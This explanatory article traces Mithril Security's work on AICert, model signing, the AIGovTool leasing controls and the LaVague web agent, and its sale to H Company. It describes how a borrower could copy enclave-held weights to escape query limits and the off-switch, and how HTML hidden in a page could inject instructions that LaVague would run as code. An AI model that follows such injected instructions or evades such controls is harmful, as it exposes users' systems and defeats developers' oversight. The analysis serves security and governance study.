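Huynh decided not to launch AICert as a product in 2023 because he saw too little demand, which he blamed on low awareness of AI security risks and fragmented regulation. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, then supported further development. Millet announced the result in *AICert v1.0* in 2024. It was still a proof of concept that ran only on Microsoft's cloud and had no outside audit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists AICert's technical overview among its references, so specialists have noticed the design, but the citation isn't evidence that developers use it.

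### Huynh on regulation

Huynh had set out his views on regulation in *The AI Act*, an article Mithril Security published in June 2023, the month the European Parliament voted on its version of the EU's AI law. He argued that evaluating a model is useless unless the company can prove that it deployed the same model. Without that proof, a company could submit a safer model for testing and then serve a cheaper one.

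He also criticized the Act for neglecting the privacy of what users send to a model. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already covers personal data in those messages, so his criticism applies better to business secrets such as source code, which may contain no personal data.

Huynh expected the cost of compliance to widen the gap between startups and large companies, although he thought transparency rules might also limit the largest firms' dominance. Mithril was building both of the protections he wanted. Stricter rules could have brought customers to AICert, but governments continued to rely on developers' own reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that none of the EU, the US and the UK has an independent technical way to check how much computing power a developer used for training.

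### Model signing

Signing a model is easier than certifying its training. Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted Sigstore, a system for signing open-source software. A publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google, and receives a certificate valid for about 10 minutes. The publisher signs the model's hash and adds the signature to a permanent public log. The publisher has no long-term key that someone could steal, and can watch the log for signatures it didn't make. Signing took about 1.5 seconds for a model with 8 billion weights and 32 minutes for one with 405 billion, and nearly all of that time was hashing.

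This would help if someone broke into EleutherAI's real page and replaced a model. It wouldn't necessarily have stopped PoisonGPT, because a valid signature from EleuterAI would only prove that EleuterAI had published the file, and the school would still have to notice the missing "h" in the name.

Signing also can't detect poison that was in the data before the publisher signed. Mihai Maruseac, a Google security engineer who worked on the system, wants to link signatures to records of training data. In a conference talk, Maruseac (2025) said this would let people look up every model that used a poisoned dataset, but it was still a plan. Unless hardware certified those records, users would have to trust the publisher to list its data honestly.

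Few publishers sign their models. Hugging Face has long offered an older signing method, but research cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of the site's models used it.

Other researchers have applied Mithril's approach to safety tests. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running a test inside an enclave, so that users can verify the result without the developer revealing its model. Mithril had planned a similar AICert feature, which would have tied a model's weights to its benchmark scores.

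### AIGovTool

Before they revived AICert, FLI and Mithril worked together on AIGovTool, which they presented in 2023. It lets a developer keep control of a model while leasing it to someone who runs it on their own machines. FLI suggested that the United States could use it to lease advanced models to allied countries.

Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* demonstrates the tool with COVIDNet, a model that looks for Covid in chest X-rays. The borrower starts an Intel SGX enclave with no model inside. After the enclave passes attestation, the developer sends it the encrypted model. Before answering a query, the enclave checks with the developer's server that the user has queries left. If the limit is 100 queries, the 101st fails until the developer grants more. The developer can also make every query fail by shutting down its server.

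A borrower therefore can't escape the controls by unplugging the network cable. But a fault at the developer's end could leave a hospital without its model. The meter also counts queries regardless of their purpose. In its article, Mithril cites cyberattacks and disinformation as reasons for building such tools, but a borrower could use all 100 queries for either.

The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) cautioned that the tool might not be deployable as it stood, because it ran on ordinary processors and needed protection against hardware attacks. GPUs with enclave support have since become available, so the attacks are now the larger problem. The borrower has the machine in its own building and could attach the kind of cheap device that broke SGX in 2025. A borrower that copied the weights this way could run them elsewhere,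 without the query limit or the off-switch.

Researchers who study hardware controls on AI have reached a similar view of enclaves. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the physical security of current devices isn't designed to withstand an untrusted operator. AIGovTool's borrower is such an operator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip and a separate processor to enforce the rules, but warns that early versions may have to compromise on security.

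*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that an off-switch for a whole chip is too drastic, because many threats don't require a complete halt and other programs may be sharing the system. AIGovTool is less disruptive, since it stops one model and leaves the rest of the machine running. Mithril also planned to add a switch that would slow a model down.

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones an international treaty would need most are the least mature. These include meters built into chips, cryptographic proof of training and hardware that enforces limits. Chipmakers might need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip meters, and another 4 years to deploy them widely. Ansari argues that such hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than impossible. Detecting tampering may be enough for a limit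 on training, because other countries could respond to a violation. Detection would help less when a developer leases out a model, because the developer might learn of the tampering only after the borrower had copied the weights.

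## Web agents: LaVague and the sale to H Company

By early 2024 Mithril had worked on enclaves for three years without finding a product that enough customers wanted. That March, Huynh joined a hackathon in San Francisco, hoping to win an Apple Vision Pro headset, and wrote a program that turned plain-English instructions into actions in a web browser. He didn't win, but he published the code under the name LaVague, and it reached first place on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers.

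In his article announcing LaVague, Huynh wrote that after a "(very) short exchange" with his team he decided to move Mithril's resources to it. He admitted that the company's work on enclaves had been less successful than he had hoped. Mithril would give LaVague's code away, sell extra features such as security and auditing to large companies, and run a hosted version for developers who didn't want to set it up themselves.

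The decision was quick and based on little evidence. Programmers had shown a burst of interest in a free tool, but BlindChat had also attracted users without showing that anyone would pay.

### What Huynh meant by a large action model

Programmers were automating websites with scripts long before language models. They use tools such as Selenium, which lets a program control a browser, for example to open a page, find a button by its label and click it. Someone has to write each script, and it may stop working when the website changes. A web agent is an AI system that works out the clicks and typing itself. Huynh's idea was to have a language model write the Selenium code.

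He called LaVague a "large action model" framework. The term described what the system did, but LaVague had no new model trained to act. When Huynh released the first version, he explained that it was less than 150 lines of code around existing language models. He got usable results by putting worked examples in the prompt and having the model reason step by step. Google's Gemma 7B returned refusals instead of code for web actions. Mistral's Mixtral could write the code on a remote server, and Huynh later got a modified version of Gemma to work on the user's own machine. He planned to fine-tune a model for the job.

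Huynh didn't expect language models to displace many workers soon, because they were less flexible and intelligent than people. He thought people should do the reasoning and planning and leave mechanical work, such as filling out forms, to machines. The first version of LaVague fit that division, since a person wrote each instruction and the software carried it out. Within months, though, Huynh's team added a component that did the planning too.

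### How LaVague carries out a task

The planning component, called the World Model, generates the next step from the user's goal and the current web page. A second component, the Action Engine, turns that step into browser code and runs it.

In one example from LaVague's documentation, the goal is to print the installation steps for Diffusers, a Hugging Face software library. LaVague starts on Hugging Face's documentation site and takes a screenshot. A component called the World Model then uses the screenshot and the goal to produce one instruction, such as "Click on Diffusers". According to Huynh's webinar on LaVague, the World Model used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which can read images.

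The Action Engine uses the page's HTML, the code that defines its contents, to identify the exact link to click. A long page can have thousands of elements, and sending them all to a language model would be slow and expensive, so a program called a retriever first selects the few pieces of HTML that best match the instruction. A language model then uses those pieces to write Selenium code that finds the link and clicks it.

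LaVague runs the code, which opens the Diffusers page, and then repeats the process with a new screenshot. The next instruction might be "Click on Installation". Once the installation steps are on the screen, the agent can report them and stop.

The World Model can therefore plan without reading any HTML, and the Action Engine can find a link without being given the overall goal. Developers can also replace one component without rebuilding the other. *LiteWebAgent* (Zhang, Rama and colleagues, 2025) describes another open-source web agent that separates choosing an action from finding the right element on the page.

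LaVague worked on live web pages, which gave it an advantage over chatbots that relied on older information. In late May 2024 Huynh, posting as dhuynh95, asked several systems for the "most trendy recent paper" on Hugging Face's papers page about LLaVA, a family of image-reading models. LaVague found a paper that had just come out, while Gemini and You.com each found one from January 2024 and OpenAI's chatbot found one from October 2023.

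Huynh presented this as beating Gemini and OpenAI, but the demonstration used a single question, which suited a tool built to open the page and read it. LaVague's default model came from OpenAI, so the result was probably better evidence for the benefit of giving a model a browser than for any difference between models.

### Open models against proprietary ones

Huynh also compared models, and reported in the title of a 2024 article that open-source language models and embeddings were better at navigating websites than Google's and OpenAI's, cost less and ran faster. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. LaVague's retriever used embeddings to match an instruction with pieces of HTML.

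LaVague's *Evaluator* describes how the project measured performance. Its test set has 250 items, each pairing an instruction with the element the agent should act on. The test scores the retriever on recall (whether it found the right HTML) and precision (how much of what it returned was relevant). If the retriever returns five pieces of HTML and only one is right, it scores 100% for recall and 20% for precision. The test then checks whether the language model picks the correct element, and times both stages.

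This is a sensible way to find out which part of the Action Engine is failing. But each item comes with a correct instruction, so the test leaves out the World Model. An agent can click exactly what it's told to and still go to the wrong page, so the model that scores best on this test doesn't necessarily finish more tasks.

Errors also add up over a long task. Huynh announced a goal of 95% accuracy on a representative set of web interactions within three months. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a ten-step task succeeds only about 60% of the time. An agent can do better if it notices a mistake in the next screenshot and goes back, but some mistakes, such as submitting a form, may be hard to undo.

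However large the open models' lead was, LaVague's documentation listed OpenAI's models as the default for both retrieval and writing code. This may be because an OpenAI account is easier to set up than a model on your own computer. Huynh's comparison covers models from early 2024, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

### Privacy and security

Huynh hoped that LaVague would lead to "transparent, private and local AI assistants" that could help people with their taxes or log in to government accounts. Users could partly achieve this by choosing a local model, but by default the World Model sent screenshots to OpenAI. LaVague also sent its developers a record of each step by default, including the user's goal, the page's address, parts of its HTML and any extra data the user had supplied.

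The developers wanted these records for a public dataset that would help people build better agents. They disclosed the collection, and users could turn it off with one setting. The documentation told users never to include personal information in their requests, and strongly recommended turning off the collection if they intended to. But filing a tax return, one of Huynh's main examples, requires personal information, so LaVague's default settings were unsuitable for it. Collecting data by default was an odd choice for a company that had spent three years arguing that people shouldn't have to expose their data to use AI.

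LaVague also ran whatever code the language model wrote. Its early instructions warned that this was "not considered a safe practice" and suggested using a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a program can do.

The danger is greater because the model reads web pages that strangers write. In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin ranked poisoned models above prompt injection as a threat, but they were assuming a chatbot that, unlike LaVague, takes no actions. An attacker could hide instructions in a page's HTML. If the retriever passed them to the model and the model followed them, LaVague would run the attacker's code on the user's computer. A sandbox would protect the user's files, but not an account the agent had already logged in to.

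### LaVague QA and the project's reception

Mithril also built LaVague QA, a version for software testers. Testers often use Gherkin, a structured form of plain English, to describe what a website should do. A test for an online shop might read, "Given that I am on the product page, when I add a pair of shoes to the cart, then the cart should contain one item." LaVague QA generated the code to perform those steps and check the result, which a programmer would ordinarily have to write.

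Web testing was probably a better use of the technology than general browsing. Testers usually work on their own company's website with invented customers, so there is less private data to expose and less risk of a malicious page. A programmer can also read the finished test before relying on it. LaVague's documentation gives no measurement to support its claim of making web testing "10x more efficient".

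LaVague was popular on GitHub, the site where developers share code. What's Trending in AI's *LaVague* lists 31 contributors and 6,366 stars, which work like bookmarks and don't show how many people used the software. LaVague's Chrome extension had 227 users, but that undercounts the total because developers could also run LaVague without it.

Development seems to have stopped less than a year after the hackathon. What's Trending in AI and DEV.co both say the code was last changed on January 21, 2025, and DEV.co counts 104 unresolved issues. Larger companies were selling web agents by that summer. Davies reported in June 2025, in *France's H Company releases 3 new agentic models*, that OpenAI's Operator agent came with a $200-a-month plan.

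### The sale to H Company

H Company, which builds AI agents, raised $220 million in its first funding round in 2024, and three of its founders left three months later. Sifted's *Secretive AI startup H Company releases series of new agents* (June 2025) reported that H had "quietly acquired" Mithril in 2024, but Dealroom's database entry *H Company* dates the deal to May 2025.

Sifted is the better source, because it interviewed Charles Kantor, then H's chief executive, who discussed the purchase. Dealroom's date may be when the deal became known. If Sifted is right, the sale probably took place in the second half of 2024, because Millet was still setting out Mithril's plans for 2025 in summer 2024 and didn't mention H. The last changes to LaVague's code would then have come after the sale.

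Kantor told Sifted that H bought Mithril for its security expertise and "talent in that field". Mithril had also built web agents, but he said that web automation "was not our angle" and that H's products didn't use Mithril's technology for it.

That account warrants some caution. Kantor was promoting three new agents, and one of them, Tester H, did a similar job to LaVague QA. Davies describes software testing as one of its main uses. A chief executive launching such a product would naturally prefer to present it as his own company's work.

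The design of H's browsing agent supports him, however. According to *Surfer-H Meets Holo1* (2025), a core ability for web agents is finding the exact coordinates of a button or menu in a screenshot. H released its own models, called Holo1, along with a test of that skill. It reported that its agent completed 92.2% of the tasks on WebVoyager, a standard test for web agents, at $0.13 per task. LaVague found elements by searching the HTML rather than a screenshot. Tester H may still have borrowed something from LaVague QA, but no evidence has emerged that it did.

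If Kantor's explanation is accurate, H bought Mithril for the work Huynh had found disappointing and didn't need the project that replaced it. Sifted didn't report the price, so it isn't clear how much H valued that expertise.

### Huynh's role since 2024

LaVague began under Huynh's personal GitHub account, then moved to Mithril's and later to its own. It had its own brand, but the people behind it worked at Mithril. The Chrome extension lists Bessaa, Mithril's chief technology officer, as its contact, and Sifted described web agents and privacy tools as two parts of Mithril's business.

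Huynh still called himself Mithril's chief executive when he announced LaVague in spring 2024. Millet's summer update covers only the privacy and governance products and doesn't mention LaVague or Huynh. Most likely the founders had split the work, with Huynh running LaVague and Millet speaking for the older products. No source reports that Huynh stepped down before the sale.

No public source establishes whether Huynh joined H after the acquisition or what his current role is. In May 2025, again posting as dhuynh95, he shared a tool he had built over a weekend that uses Google's Gemini Flash model to turn a screenshot of a website into a working page. He wrote that it was fun to "get back to weekend hacking" and didn't name an employer.
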